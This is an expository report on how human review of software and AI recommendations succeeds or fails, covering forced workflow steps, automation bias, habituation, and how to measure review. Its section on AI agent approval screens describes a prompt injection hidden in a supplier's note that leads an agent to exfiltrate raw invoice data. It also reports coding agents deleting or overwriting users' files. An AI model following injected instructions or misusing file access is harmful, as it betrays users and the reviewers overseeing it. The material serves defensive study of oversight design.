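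The benefits office could follow the same principle when its software fails: a caseworker could sign on paper and a colleague could enter the decision later. Its emergencies are more likely to involve a claimant who needs money than a debt that the office must collect that day. It could therefore let any caseworker stop a deduction immediately but keep the full check for starting one. The office should record a name and a reason each time someone uses the emergency route, and somebody has to read those records, which becomes impractical if staff use the route routinely. The four hospitals, for example, logged more than 31,000 medication overrides in a month, or about a thousand a day.

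Database administrators are harder to control, because they can remove a constraint, add a row and put the constraint back. Under the prescription rules, changing who may sign takes two people, and in a small practice the second must be a registered practitioner. In a hospital, two people approve the list of signers, and two others in a separate department enter it into the software. Collusion or an engineer with direct access to the database could still defeat these controls. When an outside company hosts the software, the daily audit must therefore report any attempt by its staff to create or alter a prescription.

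Small organisations may have only one administrator, who is also the person the gate inconveniences. After Replit separated its databases, users in the forum thread *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync* shared ways to undo the change. One suggested pointing the live application back at the test database. Replit can keep its agent out of the production database, but it can't easily stop a customer from connecting the application to a different one.

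An organisation that cannot prevent such changes can still make them easier to notice. Under the prescription rules, practitioners receive a monthly log of every controlled-drug prescription issued in their name, and they have one business day to report any they discover they did not sign. The benefits office could send each caseworker a similar list of recoveries, drawn from the payment system so that an administrator who had altered the decision table could not also edit the list.

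## Workflow design: what trials show about forced steps

Access controls can ensure that only the caseworker can sign, but they can't make her look at the payroll entries first. Workflow designers try to get her to look by adding steps, such as a warning she has to answer or a detail she has to retype. The best evidence on such steps comes from hospitals, where researchers have randomly assigned thousands of clinicians to different versions of the software they use to order drugs and tests. That software applied fixed rules, and none of the first four trials described here involved AI advice.

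### Four randomised trials

Warfarin, a blood thinner, is more likely to cause bleeding in patients who also take the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. In 2006, researchers at two University of Pennsylvania hospitals began testing a "nearly hard stop" on orders for the pair. A hard stop blocks an order, unlike a soft stop, which only warns. Penn Medicine describes the nearly hard stop as a block that clinicians can lift, but only by going through an intentionally awkward procedure to confirm that the patient needs both drugs. In *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, Strom and Schinnar (2011) describe a pop-up window that called the combination "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic. To get past it, clinicians had to phone the pharmacy or enter one specific reason, preventing a type of pneumonia. In the control group, a pharmacist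 phoned the clinician, as was usual at the hospital.

The desired response to an alert was not reordering the drug within ten minutes. Among nearly 2,000 clinicians, those with the pop-up gave this response to 57.2 percent of alerts (111 of 194), compared with 13.5 percent in the control group (20 of 148 occasions that would have triggered the alert). Because the window was short, a clinician who reordered the drug an hour later still counted as a success, and some of the pharmacists' calls may have come too late to count. The effect weakened after the first three months, although the groups still differed at the end.

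The university's ethics board stopped the trial early because four patients in the alert group had gone without treatment they needed. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, did not get it preventively. The other two went without warfarin, one for a day and one for three days. The researchers found no sign in the records that the delays had harmed anyone. Before the trial, the board had been so sure the alert would work that it questioned whether withholding it from the control group was ethical. Strom and Schinnar consider it unclear whether the benefits outweighed the delays, because nobody had reviewed what happened to the patients who received both drugs.

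Nearly the same team tested a much weaker step in *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010), which studied orders that combined warfarin with anti-inflammatory painkillers. Half of the 1,963 clinicians saw a standard passive alert, and the others saw one they had to answer. Clinicians gave the desired response to 25 percent of the alerts that required an answer and 28 percent of the passive ones. The odds ratio for inappropriate ordering was 1.22 (1 would mean no difference), with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.69 to 2.16, so the trial found no benefit but did not rule one out.

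The other two trials concerned orders that clinicians place for the wrong patient. Staff rarely report these errors, so researchers use software to find orders that a clinician withdraws within ten minutes and then places for a different patient within the next ten. Columbia University's *Our Impact* describes this method. When researchers phoned clinicians about 223 such events, 170 turned out to be wrong-patient orders. The method can't detect errors that nobody notices.

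*Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders* (Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues, 2013) used this marker to compare two identity checks across 4,028 clinicians and 901,776 ordering sessions. One group saw the patient's name, gender and age and had to click once to confirm them. Another group could not open the order screen until they typed in the patient's initials, gender and age. Compared with no check, the click cut the odds of a wrong-patient marker by 16 percent (odds ratio 0.84), and typing the details cut them by about 40 percent (odds ratio 0.60).

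American safety guidance used to recommend that hospital software display only one patient's record at a time. *Effect of Restriction of the Number of Concurrently Open Records*, a trial published in 2019, tested this with 3,356 clinicians in New York. Those limited to one record had 90.7 wrong-patient sessions per 100,000, and those allowed four had 88.0, not a significant difference. The test was weaker than its size suggests, because clinicians allowed four records had only one open in 66.2 percent of their sessions.

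The guidance has since dropped the limit. *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* (Weatherford, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) cites this trial and several non-randomised studies with the same result. It also cites reports that clinicians got round the limit by using colleagues' logins or giving orders verbally. The restriction may therefore have made the records less reliable without making patients safer.

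### Why some steps worked better than others

To retype a patient's initials and age, a clinician has to find them first, but she can click "confirm" without reading anything. The nearly hard stop worked by making the dangerous order more trouble than the alternatives. The painkiller alert did neither, since clinicians could answer it and carry on. The one-record limit removed an option that clinicians mostly weren't using.

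The kind of error probably matters as well. A clinician who orders a drug for the wrong patient will correct the slip as soon as she notices it, but one who combines warfarin with a painkiller has often done so deliberately, and the warning may contain nothing she doesn't already know. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review, cites research in which clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 percent of drug safety alerts. A brief interruption may be enough to catch a slip, while changing a deliberate choice seems to take new information or a real obstacle. This explanation fits the trials, but none was designed to test it, and their control groups differed too much to rank the steps directly.

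The invented benefits office faces both kinds of error. A caseworker with several files open could adopt a recovery in the wrong claimant's case. Having to retype the claimant's initials and year of birth would probably prevent some of these mistakes, but it would not help her realise that a wage entry is back pay.

Better information can also reduce slips without a forced step. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* covers about 2.6 million orders for 71,851 patients. Clinicians placed significantly fewer orders for the wrong patient when the patient's photograph appeared at the top of the record, and the photograph added no time to their work. This was a cohort study, so patients with photographs may have differed from those without. Still, the revised American guidance strongly recommends photographs.

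### What a few seconds cost

Forced steps slow every case, including the great majority in which nothing is wrong. In five New York emergency departments, clinicians had to wait 2.5 seconds before they could confirm the patient's identity. *Intercepting Wrong-Patient Orders in a Computerized Provider Order Entry System* (2015) reports that wrong-patient orders fell 30 percent at first and were still 24.8 percent below the old level two years later. The study was not randomised, but the initial fall remained when the researchers used inpatients as a comparison group.

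Clinicians spent an average of 4.2 seconds on each check, or about 2.1 minutes per shift according to NEJM Journal Watch. Across the departments, that added up to 1.5 hours of physicians' time for each wrong-patient event prevented. The marker counts only errors that clinicians correct themselves within minutes, so some of that time went to preventing errors they would have corrected anyway. If the check also prevented errors that nobody would have noticed, the time spent per prevented error was lower.

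Retyping takes longer than waiting. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016) reports that it took 6.6 seconds per session in Adelman's trial. In the emergency department the paper describes, the step took 6.2 seconds at first and 4.0 for clinicians who knew the system better. Testing there also found that the prompt sometimes failed to appear, so the order went through unchecked, and that the software sometimes blocked clinicians who had misidentified a patient from ordering for that patient for the rest of the visit. Forced steps therefore need testing for both bypasses and lockouts, which could delay treatment.

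If a caseworker approves three hundred recoveries in an hour, a forced step that takes six seconds per case would use half of that hour. It would slow her down, but she could spend all of that time typing initials rather than reviewing the cases.

### Drafting apart from signing

Software can also prepare a decision and leave the signature as a separate step. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (Samal, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined an alert for patients with kidney disease and high blood pressure at 15 primary care clinics. The alert appeared when the doctor opened the patient's chart, with orders for a drug and a blood test already ticked. Samal and colleagues call it a hard stop, but doctors could close it by deferring it to the next visit or overriding it with a reason. If they accepted it, the software moved the orders into a kind of shopping cart, where they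 could sign, save or cancel them.

Doctors overrode 59.6 percent of the 1,243 alerts and deferred another 14.6 percent. When they placed the orders in the cart, they signed only about a third of them there. They signed 33 to 39 percent of orders to start one of the two main types of drug, but only 12 to 14 percent of orders to adjust one. If the clinics had treated "accept" as the decision, many orders would have taken effect that no doctor went on to sign. Still, in the main trial, doctors who saw the alert took a recommended action more often than doctors who did not (49.9 against 34.6 percent), in many cases by ordering outside the alert.

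Even with the separate signature, Samal and colleagues found four cases in which a doctor had apparently signed a drug order by mistake. One patient noticed losartan, a blood pressure drug, on a list of current medications and wrote to say that they had never taken it. The alert's timing also irritated doctors, one of whom typed a plea in capital letters to remove it because it got in the way of starting a visit. Doctors could defer without giving a reason, so some may have done so to get rid of the alert.

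Separating data entry from signing seems to have made doctors more attentive in a neonatal ward in Hamadan, Iran. *Physician Order Entry Or Nurse Order Entry* (Kazemi, Fors and colleagues, 2010) compared two periods of two months each. In the first, junior doctors typed their own orders, the software warned them about wrong doses as they typed, and nurses countersigned. In the second, the doctors wrote orders on paper, nurses typed them in, and the doctors saw any warnings when they countersigned.

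The share of ordered medications with a dosing error that reached the baby fell from 12.8 to 7.6 percent, and doctors heeded 68 percent of warnings, up from 44 percent. The total number of errors hardly changed, so the improvement came mostly from catching errors. Kazemi and colleagues suggest that doctors who no longer had to type could concentrate on the warnings and benefited from rereading their orders. But the extra copying also caused 22 mismatches between paper and electronic orders, many of them because a doctor had accepted a correction on the screen and not updated the paper.

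The study was not randomised. The doctors gained experience between the two periods, and because they disliked typing orders, they had a reason to make the new arrangement look good. The task in Hamadan also differed in an important way from signing a model's draft, because the doctors were checking a copy of an order they had written themselves and already knew what it should contain. A caseworker who opens a model's proposal has no view of her own to compare it with unless she forms one first.

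### Judging the case before seeing the advice

*Cognitive forcing* means designing a step so that people have to think about a case before they can accept advice on it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos ran the best-known test with AI advice, published in 2021 as *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested replacements and identified the right ingredient in 75 percent of the meals.

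Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs: they answered first and could then revise their answer, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or they had to click to see it. The table gives the share of answers that identified the right ingredient to remove.

| Questions | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
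| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI suggested removing the wrong ingredient, participants followed the suggestion 48 percent of the time with the forcing designs, compared with 64 percent when they saw the advice immediately. People without any AI still did much better on the same questions. Forcing also did not significantly change overall accuracy, so people seem to have resisted more bad advice but lost some of the benefit of good advice. Buçinca and colleagues report that participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. The designs also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than people who don't.

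The participants were online volunteers choosing food for small payments, and the effect has not appeared in every later study. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people on the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced. Again, people less inclined to effortful thinking benefited least.

The effect of a forced step also depends on the question users must answer. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review an AI's plan for a writing task. Some had to identify the plan's unstated assumptions, some had to say how the outcome would differ if a key step changed, some did both, and some did neither. The question about assumptions reduced overreliance most and did not increase mental effort. Asking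 both questions did not add to the benefit and may have reduced it. Participants nevertheless considered the question about a changed step more helpful, so an office that relies on staff surveys to choose a question might choose the less effective one.

A designer can also withhold advice unless it contradicts the person's own answer. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, a 2026 experiment, this made participants less likely to follow the AI. They kept their answer in about 84 percent of cases when the AI wrongly contradicted a correct one, but also in about 41 percent of cases when it rightly contradicted a wrong one. Overall performance did not differ significantly between the ways of presenting advice.

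The benefits office could ask the caseworker how many months of wages count, and only then show her the model's answer of four. If she suspected back pay and entered three, she would have to resolve the disagreement, perhaps by phoning the employer. The office would also have a record of what she thought before she saw the model's figure, which an ordinary approval log lacks. She could, however, type any number just to reach the next screen.

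### Whether the person or the AI should go first

A first judgement can also influence the AI. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, is 2026's most direct comparison of AI-first and doctor-first workflows. Seventy doctors diagnosed written cases. In one group, a customised version of GPT-4 gave its opinion before the doctor did. In the other, doctors wrote down their own answers and pasted them into the system with the case. Both groups had access to a summary of where the doctor and the AI agreed and disagreed.

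Doctors scored 85 percent when the AI went first and 82 percent when it went second, not a significant difference. The second group's initial answers, given without AI, scored 75 percent. But the AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would affect a patient's care. It was also slightly faster, averaging 631 seconds per case against 688, though that difference was not significant in the main analysis.

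One reason may be that the AI repeated the doctors' diagnoses. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48 percent of the time if it had been given them and 3 percent if it had not, even though the researchers had told the model to analyse each case independently. The benefits office avoids this problem because its model makes each proposal overnight, before a caseworker opens the file. The screen can hide the finished proposal until she has answered, without passing her answer to the model.

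The trial also relied on instructions to keep the steps in order. Six of the 43 doctors in the AI-second group did not always follow them, for example pasting in the case without their own answers. Software could have required doctors to enter their answers first.

Everett and colleagues call their results exploratory. They designed the trial to detect a ten-point difference between the two orders, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. The trial also used written cases, which leave out the work of examining a patient and deciding what to ask. When the AI went second, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36 percent of cases after doctors saw its advice and fell in 8 percent. The model alone had a median score of about 90 percent, and neither group of doctors did significantly better.

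Urgency may be another reason to show advice early. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a paper on emergency medicine, discusses an experiment suggesting that when time is short, showing advice before people make a first decision balances accuracy and speed better. A benefits office can usually wait a day before it recovers a debt, so it has less reason to give up the independent first judgement.

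### Confidence signals and wording

Designers often add a confidence score so that people know when to check more carefully, but there is little evidence that this works. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found only two studies of the effect on clinicians. In one, showing the AI's certainty improved diagnosis overall, but clinicians did worse when the certainty shown was high, possibly because they stopped checking. In the other, when the AI's certainty was low, explanations helped experts but not non-experts. In the meal experiment in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), people who saw a confidence percentage whenever the AI's certainty was low did not perform significantly differently from those who saw only the explanation.

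A score can therefore direct attention away from the cases where a mistake would be hardest to spot. The model in the benefits office may assign a 97 percent confidence score to the match between the four wage entries and the claimant, yet have no information about whether one entry is back pay. The screen could instead list what the model has not checked.

The same review reports a study in which clinicians agreed with the AI more often when its advice was worded as an instruction than when it neutrally conveyed information. In a benefits system, the instruction might be "Recover 1,840 euros", while the neutral version might be "Payroll shows 1,840 euros more than the claimant declared, and nobody has checked the dates of the work", which leaves the caseworker to decide what to do. Nobody seems to have tested wording like this on benefits staff.

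### Four approval screens for AI agents

A reviewer may think carefully and still approve something harmful if the screen leaves out relevant facts. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user tells an AI agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A malicious instruction hidden in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the type of action are both allowed, so the request looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

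Hossain and colleagues gave each of 80 volunteers one of four approval screens. The simplest showed a short description of the action. The second added exact details, such as the file and recipient. The third added the user's original instruction and a chronological log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but put the action's consequence directly above the buttons, for example "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows", with links to the evidence and without labelling the action a violation. Each volunteer made twelve decisions, half of them on unsafe requests.

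| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds | 27.3 |
| Exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds | 31.6 |
| Instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds | 44.3 |
| Consequence first | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds | 43.0 |

Most of the reduction in unsafe approvals came with the added facts. Arranging those facts around the consequence reduced unsafe approvals by a further 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but this effect is uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The arrangement saved reviewers about five seconds compared with the log. When a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, the arrangement made no difference, and reviewers approved 7 of 30 such requests with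 each screen.

Hossain and colleagues also tested the software behind the fourth screen as an automatic gate, with no reviewer. It blocked any action that it classified as a violation or could not assess for lack of evidence. They ran the test with two small language models as agents. The number of runs in which an unsafe action took effect fell from 52 to 6 out of 120 with one model and from 58 to 7 out of 120 with the other. Each agent completed four fewer legitimate tasks out of 120. The test differs too much from the one with human reviewers for a direct comparison, but the results support using software to enforce the rules it can check. Hossain and colleagues propose sending cases with missing evidence to people, with the gap clearly marked.

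The volunteers were unpaid, and only 20 of them used each screen. They also saw far more unsafe requests than reviewers in most offices would. If only one request in a hundred were unsafe and the approval rates stayed the same, replacing the short description with the consequence screen would stop about 31 more unsafe actions per 10,000 requests, but reviewers would also refuse about 580 more legitimate ones. The rates would probably change, because Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main danger when violations are rare. A reviewer who has approved 99 harmless requests may spend much less than 33 seconds on the hundredth.

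## Approval without judgement

The benefits office can still collect money on decisions that nobody has thought about, even if its database is sound, the model has no access to the payment credential and the screen is clearly designed. If the caseworker would have signed just as readily had the model proposed 2,840 euros instead of 1,840, she approved the amount without judging it.

### Why a reviewer agrees with the model

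According to Sánchez's (2026) review of AI in medical diagnosis, *Augmentation or erosion?*, aviation researchers first described *automation bias*, the tendency to follow automated advice instead of checking it. A caseworker can show this bias on her first day. She can also show it after several minutes of real thought, if the model's figure has shaped how she reads the payroll entries.

*Habituation* is the weakening of a person's response to something that keeps recurring. It can happen without any advice, as when staff stop noticing an alarm that is usually false. *Rubber-stamping* is formally adopting a decision without judging the case, whatever the cause. The foreclosure documents that Jeffrey Stephan rubber-stamped, for example, involved no AI advice.

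Trust in a model can also be justified. If an audit of 5,000 simple cases found three mistakes, a caseworker has good reason to spend less time on the next simple case and more on one that involves back pay. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial of one remedy, uses the term trust calibration for matching scrutiny to the accuracy of the recommendations. A caseworker with calibrated trust may have the same adoption rate as one who has stopped checking the recommendations, but only the first slows down for an unusual case.

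Researchers usually test for automation bias by deliberately giving people wrong advice. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainee doctors in breast imaging, counted an answer as biased if it matched the AI's wrong suggestion. This can overcount bias, because a trainee might have made the same mistake alone. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists gave their reasons for revising an assessment after seeing the AI's output. Some changed their rating because the AI had drawn their attention to something they had overlooked, which is a good use of advice. When trainees changed only their confidence, the main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement.

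### Doctors who received wrong advice

Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites to review AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages and edit them before sending. Four drafts contained serious errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists them: a misspelled drug name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, missed signs of a possible blood clot, and a child's diabetic ketoacidosis (a life-threatening complication) mistaken for a stomach bug.

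In the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians missed the errors in two thirds of the wrong drafts on average, and only one physician corrected all four. Between 35 and 45 percent sent each wrong draft unedited. At least 13 physicians missed each error, so at least four per wrong draft must have edited the text and left the error in. An edit is therefore weak evidence that the physician judged the content. Afterwards, 90 percent of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance.

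No group answered the messages without AI, so the study can't show how many of these errors the drafts caused. A physician who overlooked ketoacidosis in the draft might also have overlooked it in the parent's message. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, had a better comparison. They gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. Half could consult unmodified recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and the other half could consult ones with deliberate errors in three of the cases. All 44 had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically.

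Physicians given the unmodified advice scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed advice scored 73.3 percent, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. Their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5 percent of cases with the unmodified advice and 76.1 percent in the other group. The difference was presumably larger on the three cases with flawed advice, since these averages include the three cases with sound advice. According to NEJM Clinician, using the AI was optional, and about 70 percent of participants in each group used it.

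This is discouraging for an office that plans to rely on training. But as Sánchez points out, the trial had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced the effect without preventing it.

In the best-known earlier experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. They saw a suggested rating for each one, supposedly from an AI system that in fact did not exist. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the system credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The table shows the share of mammograms that radiologists rated correctly.

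| Radiologists | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Sánchez cautions that AI systems in clinical use make far fewer errors than the one tested, and that no patient depended on the answers in the experiment. The experiment shows that experts can follow bad advice, but not how often they do so at work. Experience offered more protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study with nine readers. False AI marks cut the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable from 63.3 to 23.3 percent, while the share did not change for very experienced readers.

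The problem may also be less specific to machines than its name suggests. In one experiment Sánchez describes, wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert. A caseworker might defer to a colleague's draft in much the same way.

An AI can also mislead people by failing to flag something. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI failed to mark, their median detection rate fell from 71 percent without AI to 39 percent with it. The adoption rule does not prevent this kind of error, because when the model passes over a case, it makes no proposal for anyone to adopt. If the benefits office's model checks only for overpayments, caseworkers may stop noticing underpaid claimants.

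### What repetition does to software reviewers

Experiments with a few dozen cases show little about how reviewers change over months. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten code changes by AI agents on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. Their data cover 11,429 reviews over seven months. Reviewers could approve a change, request further changes or just comment.

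Yu and colleagues put each person's reviews in chronological order and divided them into tenths. Approval rose from 27.9 percent in the earliest tenth to 42.4 percent in the latest, while requests for changes halved, from 11.2 to 5.6 percent. Comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The typical size of the agents' changes stayed about the same. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell from 37.8 percent in January 2025 to 29.1 percent in June, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

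Yu and colleagues think habituation fits these results better than justified trust, because they expect reviewers with justified trust to approve more but inspect just as closely. This argument seems weak. Better code gives a reviewer less to comment on, and calibrated trust includes spending less effort where the agent has proved reliable. Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality, and they accept that rising approval would be rational if the agents had improved, which may have happened after updates during 2025. More than a quarter of the reviewers became less approving. Whatever caused the drift, the reviewers were not approving everything, and even in the latest tenth, about half of all reviews contained only comments.

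Planted errors give clearer evidence of habituation, because the researcher knows that approval is a mistake. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which 1,053 paid testers did coding tasks with an AI agent and answered its permission requests. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused only 13.6 percent of these commands. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Habituation explains only part of the failure, because most testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session.

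Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most permission requests with an automated check, which blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers were also working on projects that were not their own, and those who approved quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 requests. Anthropic found that in ordinary use, people approved 97 percent of permission requests but rejected 39 percent of the agent's plans. People may scrutinise a plan because they have an opinion about it, while they are less likely to have one about a single command in the middle of a task.

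In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files, 158 of them with confirmed harm such as deleted or overwritten work. Missing or ineffective user review contributed to the problem in 105 reports. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, some of which were also among the 80, the prompt did not make clear what the command would do. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

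Zhong and colleagues conclude that excessive and uninformative prompts lead users to give blanket approval. Public reports can't show how often this happens, because people seldom write about prompts that worked. The problem with the 31 uninformative prompts is also distinct from automation bias and habituation, since even an alert reviewer could not have judged those commands from the text on the screen.

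### When review catches errors

Review can remove many errors under the right conditions. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) examined 217 notes that doctors had dictated at two American healthcare organisations. The share of notes with at least one clinically significant error fell from 63.6 percent in the text produced by speech recognition software to 14.7 percent after professional transcriptionists corrected it and 7.8 percent after the doctors reviewed and signed it.

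O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *For the record*, cite the fall from 63.6 to 7.8 percent as evidence that human review makes a meaningful difference. It does, but the transcriptionists accounted for most of the fall. The doctors then reduced the number of notes with significant errors from 32 to 17, still a much better result than in Biro's study. Like the doctors in Hamadan, they were checking their own words, and the transcriptionists' main task was correction. A caseworker who reads a model's proposal between phone calls has neither advantage.

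Newer software records a whole consultation and uses a language model to write the note. O'Kane and colleagues warn that omissions in such notes may be especially hard to find, because the reviewer has to notice what is missing. In research they cite, 1.47 percent of sentences in the notes contained invented information, and 3.45 percent of sentences in the transcripts contained relevant information that the notes left out.

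Some clinicians do not accept whatever an AI writes. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 health professionals in New York used 19.4 percent of the replies an AI drafted for them. That figure is hard to interpret because the software also drafted replies to the many messages that nobody answered. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real clinics, found that a statistical test could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who did not. Both studies are evidence against wholesale copying, but neither tested whether clinicians would catch wrong advice.

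Sánchez suggests that the effort of checking may explain why AI assistance helps in some tasks and not others. AI support increased detection in randomised trials of mammography and colonoscopy, where the software marks a spot that the doctor can look at. Checking a diagnosis written in fluent prose, however, takes much the same reasoning as reaching one. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but if it is correct, it is another reason to show caseworkers the payroll entries, which they can check line by line, before the model's conclusion.

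### The arithmetic of review

Weak review can leave an organisation with more wrong decisions than no review. In a hypothetical example, a model makes 10,000 recommendations, and 500 (5 percent) are wrong. Reviewers mistakenly reject 95 (1 percent) of the 9,500 correct ones. If they catch fewer than 95 of the 500 errors, review increases the number of wrong decisions.

| Review | Wrong recommendations adopted | Correct recommendations rejected | Total wrong decisions |
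|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| Reviewers catch 60% of errors | 200 | 95 | 295 |
| Reviewers catch 15% of errors | 425 | 95 | 520 |

Let e be the share of recommendations that are wrong, c the share of those that reviewers catch, and r the share of correct recommendations that they reject. Review reduces the number of wrong decisions only if the errors it removes outnumber those it adds:

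c × e > r × (1 − e)

In the example, reviewers have to catch more than 19 percent of the errors to break even. If the model improves until only 1 percent of its recommendations are wrong, and reviewers still reject 1 percent of the correct ones, they have to catch more than 99 percent. A better model therefore makes it harder for reviewers to improve the results and gives them fewer errors to keep them alert.

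The calculation assumes that reviewers who catch an error replace it with the right outcome, and that all wrong decisions are equally bad. In the benefits office, adopting a wrong proposal takes money from someone who does not owe it, while rejecting a correct one leaves a debt uncollected. If the office considers the first mistake three times as bad, the weighted total of mistakes is 1,500 without review and 1,370 with the weak review (three times 425, plus 95). Even reviewers who catch only 15 percent of the errors would then do some good, before counting their salaries. A legal duty to involve a person does not depend on this calculation.

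Experiments suggest that the problem occurs in practice. epocrates describes a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which working with an AI improved results when people were better than the model and worsened them when the model was better. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, quoted in Medical Economics, found that teams of physicians and AI did not outperform the AI alone. Part of the reason may be *algorithm aversion*, a tendency to override algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate. This tendency is strongest among highly trained experts and would raise r in the formula. Experts may therefore both reject good advice and follow bad advice.

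### Measures of review and how they mislead

The simplest measure is the *override rate*, the share of recommendations that reviewers reject or change. In the invented example, the reviewers who catch 60 percent of the errors reject 395 recommendations, about 4 percent, and those who catch 15 percent reject 170, or 1.7 percent. But a reviewer who rejected 4 percent of the recommendations at random would have nearly the same override rate as the reviewers who catch 60 percent. She would catch about 20 of the 500 errors and reject about 380 correct recommendations, leaving about 860 wrong decisions instead of 295.

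Sánchez notes that even a mediocre model can have an override rate near zero if the cases are easy or the software gives people no opportunity to disagree. A high rate may mean that clinicians are tired of alerts. Sánchez recommends studying override rates alongside clinical audits rather than using them alone to judge performance.

Recorded review times often include time when nobody is reviewing. In Yu's study, the median time between an agent submitting a change and a person reviewing it rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, even as comments became rarer. Most of that time was probably waiting. Zhou and colleagues recorded an average "physician review time" of more than four and a half days because they counted from the return of the transcript to the signature. The time a file stays open is a closer measure of review, but it also includes interruptions such as phone calls and lunch. Very short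 times are more informative, because a reviewer who had an unfamiliar file open for four seconds can't have read it.

*Seeded cases*, or planted wrong proposals, measure the catch rate directly. They can mislead if the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones, and an office that plants only wrong amounts won't learn whether caseworkers notice missing information. Frequent errors may also keep reviewers more alert than usual. In Biro's study, 4 of 18 drafts were wrong, and anyone who noticed the first error had good reason to look for more. An office also needs to plant correct proposals that look suspicious, because a caseworker who rejected everything would have a perfect catch rate.

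Small samples also make estimates of catch rates imprecise. If a caseworker catches 12 of 20 planted errors, her estimated catch rate is 60 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 36 to 81 percent. The office could pool a whole team's results, but then it would not know which members need help. It also has to prevent planted proposals from taking effect, because a caseworker who adopts one creates a valid adoption record. The payment system would need a list of planted cases, hidden from caseworkers.

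An office can also have caseworkers decide a sample of cases without the model. Sánchez proposes regular checks of this kind for clinicians, partly because of a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland. In colonoscopies without AI, they found adenomas, growths that can become cancer, in 28.4 percent of patients before their centres introduced AI and in 22.4 percent afterwards. The study was not randomised and covered only the three months before and the three months after the introduction, so other changes may explain the fall. But if caseworkers similarly lost the ability to recognise back pay, their override rates and review times might not change.

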